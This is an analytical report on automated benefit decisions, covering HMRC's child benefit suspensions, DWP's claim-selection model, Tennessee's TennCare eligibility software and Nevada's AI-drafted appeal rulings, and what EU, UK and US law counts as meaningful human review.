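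HMRC stopped payments to the other 3,656 claimants and asked them for evidence. It found 61% of them ineligible and considered this a success, because its other child benefit checks found fraud or error in about 50% of cases. But even with the employment check, it had stopped payments to 1,411 claimants who turned out to be entitled to them.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the check from the start of the process. In an answer published by UK Parliament (2025), a minister said HMRC did this "to streamline the process". HMRC told the National Audit Office that the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and that the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. It still went ahead with the suspensions. Operational staff agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

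The Home Office data also covered five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the expansion had begun. The longer period brought in old holidays such as Pilbrow's, and even claims for children born after the supposed absence.

Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, called dropping the employment check a "costly error", BBC News reported. It was, but keeping the check could have spared fewer than four in ten of the claimants who lost payments they were entitled to. HMRC later ran a simpler version on the suspended cases and restored 5,327 payments by mid-November 2025. By April 2026, it had established by other means that another 8,829 claimants were eligible. Asking for evidence before stopping the money could have protected many of them too.

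### What families had to prove

HMRC's letter told claimants that their payments had already stopped and gave them a month to prove that they lived in the UK. It asked for tickets showing when they left and returned, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school or nursery, and a summary of medical records. Someone who had cancelled a trip would have struggled to provide the tickets. If a claimant did not reply, HMRC ended their entitlement.

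Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with 73 questions, 27 of them about their partner. HMRC had lengthened the letter to get more information about people who might keep their benefit under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the European Union. But it sent the letter to everyone who had travelled to those countries, whatever their nationality, and believes these travellers made up most of the claimants. Nobody had tested the longer letter. As in Robodebt, claimants had to gather evidence about events years earlier, although HMRC could have looked up some of the facts itself.

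HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. This matters because UK data protection law, as amended in 2025, attaches safeguards to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Before suspending a payment, staff had checked whether the claimant had died, no longer received the benefit, was already under investigation or was a government employee posted abroad. These checks could not show whether an ordinary family was in the UK, so staff had little to base a judgement on when they stopped the money.

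HMRC said that staff also considered other circumstances, such as a claimant asking for more time. A claimant could not have asked for this before the suspension, because she did not yet know about the enquiry. Staff also started cases quickly, opening 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, compared with 219 in the first week.

Staff exercised more judgement afterwards, when they assessed the evidence. In October and November, HMRC set up a dedicated phone team, let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and gave them four more weeks to respond. It backdated payments to those it found eligible. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each.

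### Why the January figures were misleading

In January 2026, HMRC reported that most of the families had been entitled to their money. HMRC told the Treasury Committee that payments had resumed for 17,048 claimants, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) said that 1,109 claimants had been found ineligible and 5,637 cases were still open. HMRC has since revised all three figures. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave the corrected monthly totals and the latest results in a letter of 2 September.

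| Date of the figures | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 |
| End of 2025, as revised | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The revision moved more than 4,000 cases out of the eligible column. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that HMRC had mistakenly included cases that staff had screened but never opened as enquiries.

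HMRC also settled eligible cases sooner than ineligible ones. In the January figures, about 94% of closed cases were eligible, which made the travel data look almost useless. By July, the share had fallen to about 61%, because staff had closed thousands of the remaining cases as ineligible in January and February.

Even the July figures do not show exactly how many people had left the country. The ineligible group can include people who never replied, perhaps because the letter went to an old address or they could not manage the paperwork. The eligible group includes people who confirmed by phone without documents, which the National Audit Office thought had probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC reversed some results after people asked it to reconsider and provided more evidence, which helped bring the ineligible total down from 9,600 in March.

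The scheme found real overpayments, and HMRC estimates that it saved £60 million. HMRC argued that questioning a small group was better than requiring every parent to reconfirm eligibility regularly. That is a good reason to use travel data to decide which parents to question, but it does not justify stopping payments before those parents have answered.

Asking claimants before stopping their payments would have cost little. A family with two children receives about £195 a month at 2026–27 rates. If all 9,300 ineligible claimants had two children, paying them for another month would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover it.

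Since March 2026, HMRC has contacted claimants before suspending payments, and suspends them only if the claimant does not reply within a month. It has restored the employment check, added ferry and Channel Tunnel data, and stopped asking for school and medical letters. By 27 July, it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claimants ineligible. The share found ineligible may change considerably, as it did in 2025, because most cases were still open.

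### Choosing which Universal Credit claims to review

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is considering whether to use the same travel data and has begun looking for long absences in bank records. In October 2026, its *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* announced the first notice requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest undeclared savings or too long a stay abroad. DWP said that a flag did not indicate fraud. HMRC's experience shows that claimants also need their payments to continue while staff investigate a flag.

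DWP's machine-learning trial covers Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The model picks claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a person is receiving the right amount. DWP carries out more than a million of these reviews a year, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. Claimants have 14 days to provide evidence, sometimes including documents that are years old, and can lose their benefit if they do not.

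DWP says that a member of staff will always make the decision on a selected case, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in November 2026. DWP's most senior official, Sarah Healey, said that the trial would follow existing equality standards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform well. DWP also says that the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion.

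The Administrative Fairness Lab objects that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. At a million reviews a year, people would go through about 790,000 that find nothing wrong. The 21% figure describes the review programme, not the accuracy of the model on trial. It could even support using a model, because if better selection doubled the share to 42%, DWP could find the same number of errors with half as many reviews. But a better average would not show which groups the model selected too often.

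In February 2024, DWP analysed an earlier model that selected Universal Credit claims for possible fraud investigation. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in what happened to them.

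DWP nevertheless concluded that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a person always made the final decision. It gave similar reassurance about race, sex and other characteristics that it had not analysed. This reasoning is weak because the person deciding sees only the claims that the model selected. She can clear someone whose payments are correct, but she cannot spare that person the review or find errors in the other claims.

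The published evidence does not settle which groups were worse off. The Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. However, DWP redacted so much of the 2024 analysis that Computer Weekly could not tell whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly selected, so the Lab's claim needs other evidence. DWP said it had expected differences by age and disability because people in these groups tend to receive higher payments. Higher payments could make an error more expensive but do not show that errors are more common.

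The department says it must keep some of the new model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system. This makes sense for criteria based on things claimants could easily change. For example, if the model flagged savings just below the legal limit, people who knew this could move their money. The argument is weaker for withholding results by age or disability, which claimants cannot change to avoid a review. Fraudsters using stolen identities might exploit such figures, but the department could limit this risk by publishing them only for broad groups.

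### Accurate decisions after unequal selection

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, 100 of whom receive the wrong amount. The department randomly selects 200 people from group A and 100 from group B for review, and its reviewers never make a mistake.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong payments | 100 | 100 |
| Claims reviewed | 200 | 100 |
| Errors found | 20 | 10 |
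| Correctly paid claimants reviewed | 180 | 90 |
| Errors left undiscovered | 80 | 90 |

As in the Dutch example of two groups of families, reviewers find more errors in group A only because they check more of its claims. They also review twice as many correctly paid people in group A as in group B. If each review takes a claimant five hours, correctly paid people spend a total of 900 hours on reviews in group A and 450 in group B. Better reviewers could not narrow this gap, because the reviewers in this example already make no mistakes.

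The department would find nothing wrong by checking the final decisions, because every decision is correct and 10% of reviews find an error in each group. The inequality appears only when the department compares the shares of correctly paid people it reviewed, which are 180 out of 900 (20%) in group A and 90 out of 900 (10%) in group B. In a real programme, estimating these shares would again require a random sample of all claims.

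If some of the errors are underpayments, members of Group A also have an advantage, because they are more likely to get money they are owed. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports that officials' mistakes led to £1.2 billion in underpayments in 2024–25. If a model looked only for overpayments, the claimants it selected would be less likely to gain in this way.

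The department would have a better reason for its choice if errors were more common in group A. If 200 people in that group received the wrong amount, the same 200 reviews would find about 40 errors, a better use of staff time than reviews in group B. But they would also burden about 160 of the 800 correctly paid people, still 20%. That burden would be easier to justify if the reviews were less demanding. According to Polish Express, the Administrative Fairness Lab wants DWP to review each person at most once a year, explain why it is reviewing a claim and ask for fewer documents.

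HMRC's travel data did produce unequal results. Marks reported that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants whom HMRC investigated, or 90%, were eligible. The figure for everyone else was about 60%. Staff cleared the Northern Ireland families only after HMRC had stopped their payments. To prevent this from happening again, HMRC stopped selecting Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. At first it also excluded those who had travelled elsewhere, but it began selecting them again in April 2026 because their rate of ineligibility was similar to that in the rest of the UK.

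## The United States: reaching a person or a hearing after an automated denial

An American state generally has to hear from people before it ends their welfare payments, whereas HMRC stopped families' child benefit and then asked them for evidence. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitles people on welfare to notice and a hearing before they lose their benefits. The notice must give reasons, and the hearing must take place "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee on the state's health insurance programme, lists what federal judges now expect in such a notice: the intended action, the reason for it, the specific legal provision that requires it, and the right to appeal.

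A second rule, in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, bars an agency from cutting off someone's benefits because of a computer match until it has verified the match and let her respond, according to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian. The article does not suggest that a person must verify the match, so the claimant's chance to respond may be the only point at which anyone hears her side.

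### Waiting hours for a video call

*Goldberg* concerned people already on welfare. Someone making a new claim for unemployment benefits can get stuck at the identity check, before there is any decision to appeal. At least 25 state agencies hired ID.me to run this check during the pandemic, for nearly $45 million in total. As in Colorado, people who failed the face match had to talk to an ID.me employee by video.

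Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated the waits. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) reports that 10% to 15% of users needed a video call. In April 2021, the average wait was at least four hours in 14 of the 21 states for which ID.me supplied figures. It was almost six hours in Washington state and nearly ten in North Dakota.

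In New Jersey, the average wait was six minutes. The state had also hired another company to check people's identities in person, and the committees took this as evidence for in-person options. They did not report how many people used the in-person checks, but diverting even a few people can greatly shorten a queue. Suppose 120 people an hour fail the face match and staff can interview 100. The queue grows by 20 people an hour, so someone who joins it after ten hours waits two hours. If 20 of the 120 go to an office instead, no queue forms.

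ID.me once let people book appointments, but stopped because it decided that appointments were "hindering efficiency". It also did not offer to call people back. These policies may have kept its staff busier, but they were hard on anyone using a borrowed phone or a library computer. In 2021, about 15% of American adults had no smartphone and 23% had no desktop or laptop.

Democrats led both committees, but the waiting times came from ID.me's own data. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the company called the long waits "short-lived and temporary" and blamed them on fraud. ID.me also told CyberScoop that it had since hired more staff. Fraud was a serious problem, though ID.me could not show the committees how it had arrived at its chief executive's estimate of $400 billion. The Labor Department's inspector general had identified $45.7 billion in potential fraud from claims data, and put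 all potentially improper payments, including honest mistakes, at $163 billion.

Agencies also need their own figures on waiting times. In April 2021, ID.me told the Internal Revenue Service, a prospective customer, that the wait was about two hours.

### How Tennessee's software lost eligible people

The states run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the federal government partly funds it. Tennessee's programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it began using the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which the consulting firm Deloitte built. TEDS applies fixed rules to check whether people fit any of more than 40 eligibility categories, and it can approve or reject them without an official's involvement.

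Several of the faults affected people who had once received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for elderly and disabled people with little money. One eligibility category is for people who became disabled before 22 and lost SSI when they started to receive Social Security through a parent. The state ignores their Social Security income. For people in another category, it ignores only the cost-of-living increases since their SSI ended. Suppose a man receives $1,500 a month from Social Security, $300 of which comes from such increases, and the income limit is $914. He qualifies in the first category, where his countable income is zero, but not in the second, where it is $1,200. When TennCare moved its records into TEDS, the software put Michael Hill in the second category although he belonged in the first, and TennCare began ending his coverage.

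Moving the records also mixed up families. DiJuana Davis's case had the same number in the old system as another family's, so TennCare merged the two and sent her letters to the wrong address. She never received TennCare's requests, so she could not answer them, and in August 2019 she and her five children lost their coverage. TennCare restored it in October, but by then she was pregnant and could no longer have an operation that TennCare had approved. The court found that the operation would have prevented serious complications in her pregnancy. TennCare could not tell which other families it had sorted wrongly, so it relied on them to appeal or apply again.

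Employees were supposed to make up for some of the missing data. Until 2020, they had to search the records by hand for signs that someone belonged in one of the categories for former SSI recipients, but did not always do so. As late as 2023, an employee looked for Patrick Guyton's marker only in the "normal place", did not see it, and put him in the wrong category. This resembles the omission errors in the cockpit experiments. But Guyton's mother also wrote on a form that he was in a programme for people with intellectual disabilities and sent documents to prove it. TennCare still sent him a notice ending his coverage, and admitted the mistake only after she appealed.

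### Notices and a call centre that steered people away from appeals

To contest one of these decisions, people had to know what TennCare had got wrong. TennCare told them in its notices that it had considered them for different kinds of coverage, but this was not always true. Hill's sister, who handled his case, read this and believed that TennCare had already considered the category he belonged in. Until December 2022, the only legal reference in the notices was to a 95-page set of rules. More than 179,000 people received notices with this reference. TennCare had known since August 2019 that it had to cite a specific rule, but it prioritized other system changes.

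People who phoned reached a call centre staffed by about 400 employees of a contractor, who could not make eligibility decisions. They were trained to suggest a new application to callers who had missed the appeal deadline, although TennCare accepted late appeals if there was a good reason. One worker wrongly told Davis that her only option was to apply again.

Applying again can be much worse than appealing, because a successful appeal can restore coverage from the day it ended. Jackson Turner, a child, lost his coverage in July 2018. His mother found out in March 2019 and appealed, but TennCare closed the appeal as too late. When it eventually accepted that he qualified, it backdated his coverage only to an application from September 2019, leaving him uninsured for more than a year. Cases like his can also make appeal results understate the software's errors, because a successful new application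 does not count as a successful appeal.

### A lawyer's check before the hearing

People had 40 days to appeal, and those who appealed within 20 days of the notice kept their coverage in the meantime. Staff first tried to resolve the appeal. If they did not, a TennCare lawyer checked whether it raised a "valid factual dispute", meaning a disagreement that would have entitled the person to coverage if she was right. If the lawyer saw no such dispute, TennCare sent the person a letter asking for more information. It closed the appeal without a hearing if she did not reply or the lawyer still saw no valid dispute.

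The idea behind this check is sensible, because a hearing cannot help a woman who agrees that she earns $3,000 a month and only thinks the income limit should be higher. Federal rules allow a state to refuse a hearing when the law requires an automatic change to people's benefits. But TennCare treated its ordinary eligibility requirements as laws of this kind, and almost any termination rests on such a requirement.

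Carlissa Caudill had advanced lung disease and received SSI, which automatically qualified her for coverage, but TEDS had not registered her SSI. TennCare sent her a questionnaire that did not ask about SSI. When she appealed, TennCare asked her what mistake she thought it had made, then closed the appeal because she had not given it the facts it needed. Her coverage ended that day. She applied twice more, and TennCare refused her both times. TennCare checked and restored her coverage only after lawyers from the Tennessee Justice Center, a legal charity, pointed out that she received SSI. She had gone two months without coverage and had put off treatment because she could not pay.

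Caudill needed to know which fact was missing from the software, and TennCare had not told her. The lawyer screening her appeal looked at what she had said and at the documents in TEDS, so the same gap in the records could cause both the software and the lawyer to miss a valid case. The rule required only a claim that would succeed if it was true. The National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer* (2024) slightly overstates this requirement when it claims that people had to prove at the outset that they would win, but the difference mattered little in practice for someone in Caudill's position.

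### What the court held

In *A.M.C. v. Smith*, 35 children and adults sued on behalf of everyone who had lost TennCare coverage since March 2019. After a five-day trial, the court ruled in August 2024 that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the Constitution's due process clause and the Americans with Disabilities Act. It held that TennCare had unlawfully denied people hearings through its check for a valid factual dispute, and that its notices were misleading and had to cite specific rules. TennCare also had to tell people that it accepted late appeals if they had a good reason for being late, and that they could send in missing documents up to 90 days after losing coverage. TennCare had not told people about either option because it feared that they would delay, but it offered no persuasive evidence that they would.

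TennCare argued that TEDS was designed to consider every category, and that the mistakes came from bad data, employees' errors or other defects. The court replied that these were all TennCare's own mistakes. The court was right to reject TennCare's distinction between the system's design and these other causes, since Caudill would have lost her coverage either way.

The plaintiffs lost some of their arguments, including that a notice must explain why someone does not qualify under each of the 40 or more categories. Such a notice would be very long and mostly useless to the reader. Caudill might have seen the mistake from a shorter list of the facts TennCare had relied on, including whether she received SSI.

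The court ruled only on whether TennCare had broken the law. The plaintiffs want TennCare to restore coverage to every class member who has lost it, until it can check their eligibility reliably. The court ordered the two sides to try mediation first and will hold a hearing on remedies if that fails, according to the Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The center's *Litigation* page describes the case as ongoing and notes that appeals may follow.

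### Why 84% is not reassuring

TennCare told the court that between March 2019 and October 2022 it received 88,604 appeals, filed on time, about terminations and eligibility checks.

| What happened to the appeal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved in the person's favour without a hearing | 74,629 | 84.2% |
| Went to a hearing | 6,706 | 7.6% |
| Withdrawn | 1,502 | 1.7% |
| None of these | 5,767 | 6.5% |

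The ruling does not state how many people won their hearings, so the overall success rate is known only to be between 84% and 92%. Nearly half of the hearings took place more than 90 days after the appeal. About 800 people whose appeals took more than 90 days had no continued coverage while they waited.

The figures also do not show what share of the people who lost coverage appealed. The ratio of the 88,604 appeals to the 179,000 people who received the 95-page reference is about a half, but it is not an appeal rate. Hill's family and lawyers filed several appeals for him, while a single appeal by Davis covered six people. Some people also appealed before they had received a final notice.

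This high success rate doesn't measure how often TEDS was wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, as in Australian aged care. TennCare could also resolve an appeal in someone's favour because they had since sent a missing document. For most of this period, the state had suspended most terminations because of the pandemic, which may have made it easier to settle appeals by leaving people insured.

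A high success rate on appeal does not show that the appeals system protects people, because it leaves out those who wrongly lost benefits and never appealed. Suppose two states each end coverage for 10,000 people, receive 500 appeals and decide 420 of them, or 84%, in the person's favour. In the first state, those 420 were the only mistakes. The second state wrongly ended coverage for 6,000 people, of whom 5,580 either did not appeal or lost their appeal, but it would report the same 84% success rate.

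The share of mistakes that appeals correct depends on two things:

share of mistakes corrected = share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

If one in ten wrongly refused people appeals and 84% of them win, appeals correct 8.4% of the mistakes. Even if all of them won, appeals would correct only 10%. A state in this position would help far more people by sending clearer notices than by holding better hearings.

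Some people win their appeals too late to prevent the harm. The Contrarian describes Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana who lost her benefits in 2009 for missing an appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died.

Getting a decision reversed may not stop the same mistake from happening again. In May 2023, TennCare sent a termination notice to Curtis Amos, who is paralysed and needs 11 hours of professional nursing a day. It reversed the decision but repeated the mistake in June. In August, an employee wrongly ended his coverage without notice, and his lawyers found out only because they checked his online account. The court wrote in its ruling that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get healthcare they are entitled to.

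Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that appeals are the only built-in way to turn such systems back towards supporting people, and that effective appeals make an agency bear some of the burden of its errors. Tens of thousands of successful appeals must have taken up a good deal of TennCare's staff time, yet it did not load the data for some disability categories properly until April 2023. An agency can also look for its mistakes without waiting for an appeal. In 2020, TennCare started asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that someone had really lost SSI before refusing coverage on that basis. The 1988 act calls for this kind of verification, which protects people who would never have appealed.

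### The case for automated renewal

The same software also keeps many people insured. TennCare has to check everyone's eligibility each year, except those in exempt categories. If its own records or outside data show that a person still qualifies, in her current category or another one, its policy is to renew her coverage automatically, without requiring her to return a form by a deadline. TEDS can often approve new applications and renewals overnight, which neither of the systems it replaced could do.

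People have also lost benefits under paper-based systems. A 2019 investigation by *The Tennessean* found that at least 220,000 children had lost TennCare coverage or were at risk of losing it under a system that relied heavily on mailed forms, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. Returning to manual processing could lead to some of the same losses.

TennCare would also struggle to find the staff. Each month before the pandemic, it handled about 100,000 annual renewals and 200,000 checks prompted by new information, such as a change of income. If an official spent half an hour on each, the work would take 150,000 hours a month and require about 1,000 full-time staff.

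These are strong arguments for letting software approve people but much weaker ones for letting it end their coverage, because a mistaken approval costs the state money for a while, whereas a mistaken termination can leave a patient without treatment. TennCare could renew people automatically and still have an official review each proposed termination, which would involve only some of the 300,000 monthly checks. The official would need time to search beyond the screen that misled Guyton's caseworker.

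### Nevada's AI-drafted appeal rulings

Nevada's employment department had too few referees, the officials who hear unemployment appeals. In 2024, it still had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. Because of the shortage, the department asked Google for a tool that could draft the referees' rulings.

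In Nevada unemployment appeals, a referee still holds the hearing, where both sides present evidence and testimony. The hearing takes place on Zoom, and the AI software works from a transcript, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes how the software searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals for relevant material and uses it to recommend a decision. The referee must verify the findings and the sections of law before signing the ruling.

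The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* has the most detailed figures on time savings. Officials expect the tool to draft a ruling in about five minutes, and a department spokesperson said that review could add 10 to 30 minutes. A ruling would therefore take 15 to 35 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without the tool. Referees might save no time on the simplest cases and would save the most on complicated ones, which also require the most checking.

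The time a referee needs to check a draft properly depends on the kind of mistake. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes left out information from the case documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed. A referee can catch a wrong citation by looking up the law, but to notice missing information, she has to read the whole file, which is part of the work the tool is supposed to save.

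The contract with Google requires at least 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, and the department wants to do slightly better. At 90%, a backlog of 10,000 appeals would have produced about 1,000 wrong drafts for referees to catch. Critics quoted by Fortune (2024) worried that reviewers would only glance at cases. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, thinks the platform is secure but also worries about reviewers trusting the AI too much.

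Nevada's referees have an advantage over most of the reviewers in the experiments because they heard the witnesses themselves. The department could build on this advantage by having each referee write down the outcome and main reasons right after the hearing, before the draft can influence her.

The state approved the contract in August 2024 and expected to start using the tool within months. But the tool was not accurate enough, and in March 2026 the department was still promising to introduce it "in the coming weeks", according to a report carried by Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). By then, the backlog that had justified the tool had subsided, and the state had spent about $1.1 million of the full $2.6 million cost.

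The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column, reports that the department has now introduced the tool. Claimants still get a hearing before a person, but they cannot opt out of having the tool used to draft the ruling. The column warns that they may not know the state is using AI in their appeal. State senator Dina Neal, whose bill to increase oversight of AI failed in 2025, plans to try again in the 2027 session.

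## What the law counts as human review

The European Union's main legal limit on automated decisions applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated. It would cover AI-drafted rulings like Nevada's only if the referee's role were a formality. Many other countries have copied this limit, so a claimant's rights often depend on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

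### Article 22 and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing, stopping or reclaiming a benefit has legal effects. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition, so an agency can break it even if the claimant never objects.

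An organisation may still automate a decision if it needs to do so for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies mostly need such a law, because a claimant has no contract with the state and consent means little from someone who would otherwise go without the money.

The text of Article 22 of the GDPR gives benefit claimants less protection than customers. When a decision is automated under a contract or with consent, people have at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, the article requires only that the law include suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice largely closed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which said that such laws must provide the same three rights. Even so, human intervention is only a fallback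 for claimants who ask for it.

National laws set the remaining rules. Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions that are necessary for a legal duty or public task, but not on the basis of profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone. Software can therefore work out child benefit from a child's age, but cannot refuse a claim because of a risk score. Germany's social security code allows fully automated decisions when nothing about the case calls for an official to handle it. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant reports and the software would miss.

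### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it had not decided anything, because the lender chose whether to lend.

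The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's final step had counted, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

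The ruling concerned contracts, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a public authority that acts on a score. Suppose an official spends a minute on each case that scores above 0.8, and the office stops payment in 98 of every 100. The decision then in effect rests on the score. If the official first obtains payslips and then stops payment in 30 of the 100, the score has only determined whom she asks for payslips. The Court did not say at what point between these examples a score stops counting as the decision. The Dutch data protection authority advised its government in 2024 that using software to select people for checks can also fall under Article 22, so the article may cover flags like those that delayed Dutch childcare payments.

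The Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of how the organisation actually used their data, and that providing a formula is not enough. This right gives agencies another reason to claim that an official made the decision.

### What regulators mean by "meaningful"

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines how governments and regulators describe the reviewer's job. In 2018 guidance, the EU's data protection authorities said that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office wrote in 2020 that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because someone has "rubber-stamped" it. Green found no precise definition of meaningful human involvement in any of these documents but identified three common requirements.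 The reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the result, must understand how the system works, and must weigh all the relevant information.

The Dutch data protection authority went further in guidance it published for consultation in 2025. Under this guidance, organisations should consider the reviewer, the technology, the working process and who is responsible for making the review work. The guidance also treats time pressure as a possible cause of failed review. This improves on the older tests, which an official with full authority and training could meet despite having only four minutes per case.

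*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown that they were qualified to judge. The company had to prove that the review was real, which seems right because a driver or a benefit claimant cannot see how a review is done.

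Regulators also warn that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Green objects that this warning encourages reviewers to override the system whether or not doing so improves decisions. The earlier example of two offices with the same override rate supports his objection. Frequent agreement is a good reason to inspect a system, but it is not enough to determine whether the review is meaningful.

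### The amendment that has not passed

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the new version for no longer being framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's text instead set out when organisations may automate decisions. It also clarified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

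The amendment has not become law. The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, appeared to drop the restructuring in its first draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that its second draft kept the prohibition and moved the point about contracts to the preamble. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks between the institutions must wait until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November.

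What happens to the contract exception will make little difference to benefits. Changes to the right to see one's own data could matter more, because claimants need to know what an agency holds about them before they can show that it is wrong. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), treats a request for data as abusive if the person making it intends to adversely affect a court case or burden public authorities. This should not cover an honest claimant preparing an appeal, but an agency could use it to delay her.

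### The AI Act's duties, and their delay

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, oversight duties apply whether or not a person makes the final decision. The act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret an output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Agencies must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them in the role.

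Awareness is a modest aim. The act sets no minimum time per case and does not require an agency to measure how many errors its staff catch. Before using a high-risk system, a public body must assess the risks to people's rights and describe how it will oversee the system, but it does not have to show that the oversight works. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the result. This right applies even when the decision is not solely automated, unlike the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

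These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU adopted amendments to the act on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The amendments postponed the duties for benefit systems to 2 December 2027, the date in the compromise text reported in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

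The act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which leaves a larger gap for benefits than the delay does. Michigan's logic trees and Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside the act, although they harmed far more people than many machine-learning systems have.

### Britain, the United States and New Zealand

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then largely reversed its default in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement if it tells them about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, so they can apply to some disability benefit decisions. The act requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful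 to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can add detail by regulation, so the government has some power to decide what its own agencies must do.

These safeguards might make little difference, as HMRC's child benefit suspensions show. Even if a court had found the staff's involvement too slight to be meaningful, the new rules would mainly have required HMRC to let parents respond and reach an official, which it already did after stopping the payments. The safeguards don't require an agency to keep paying in the meantime.

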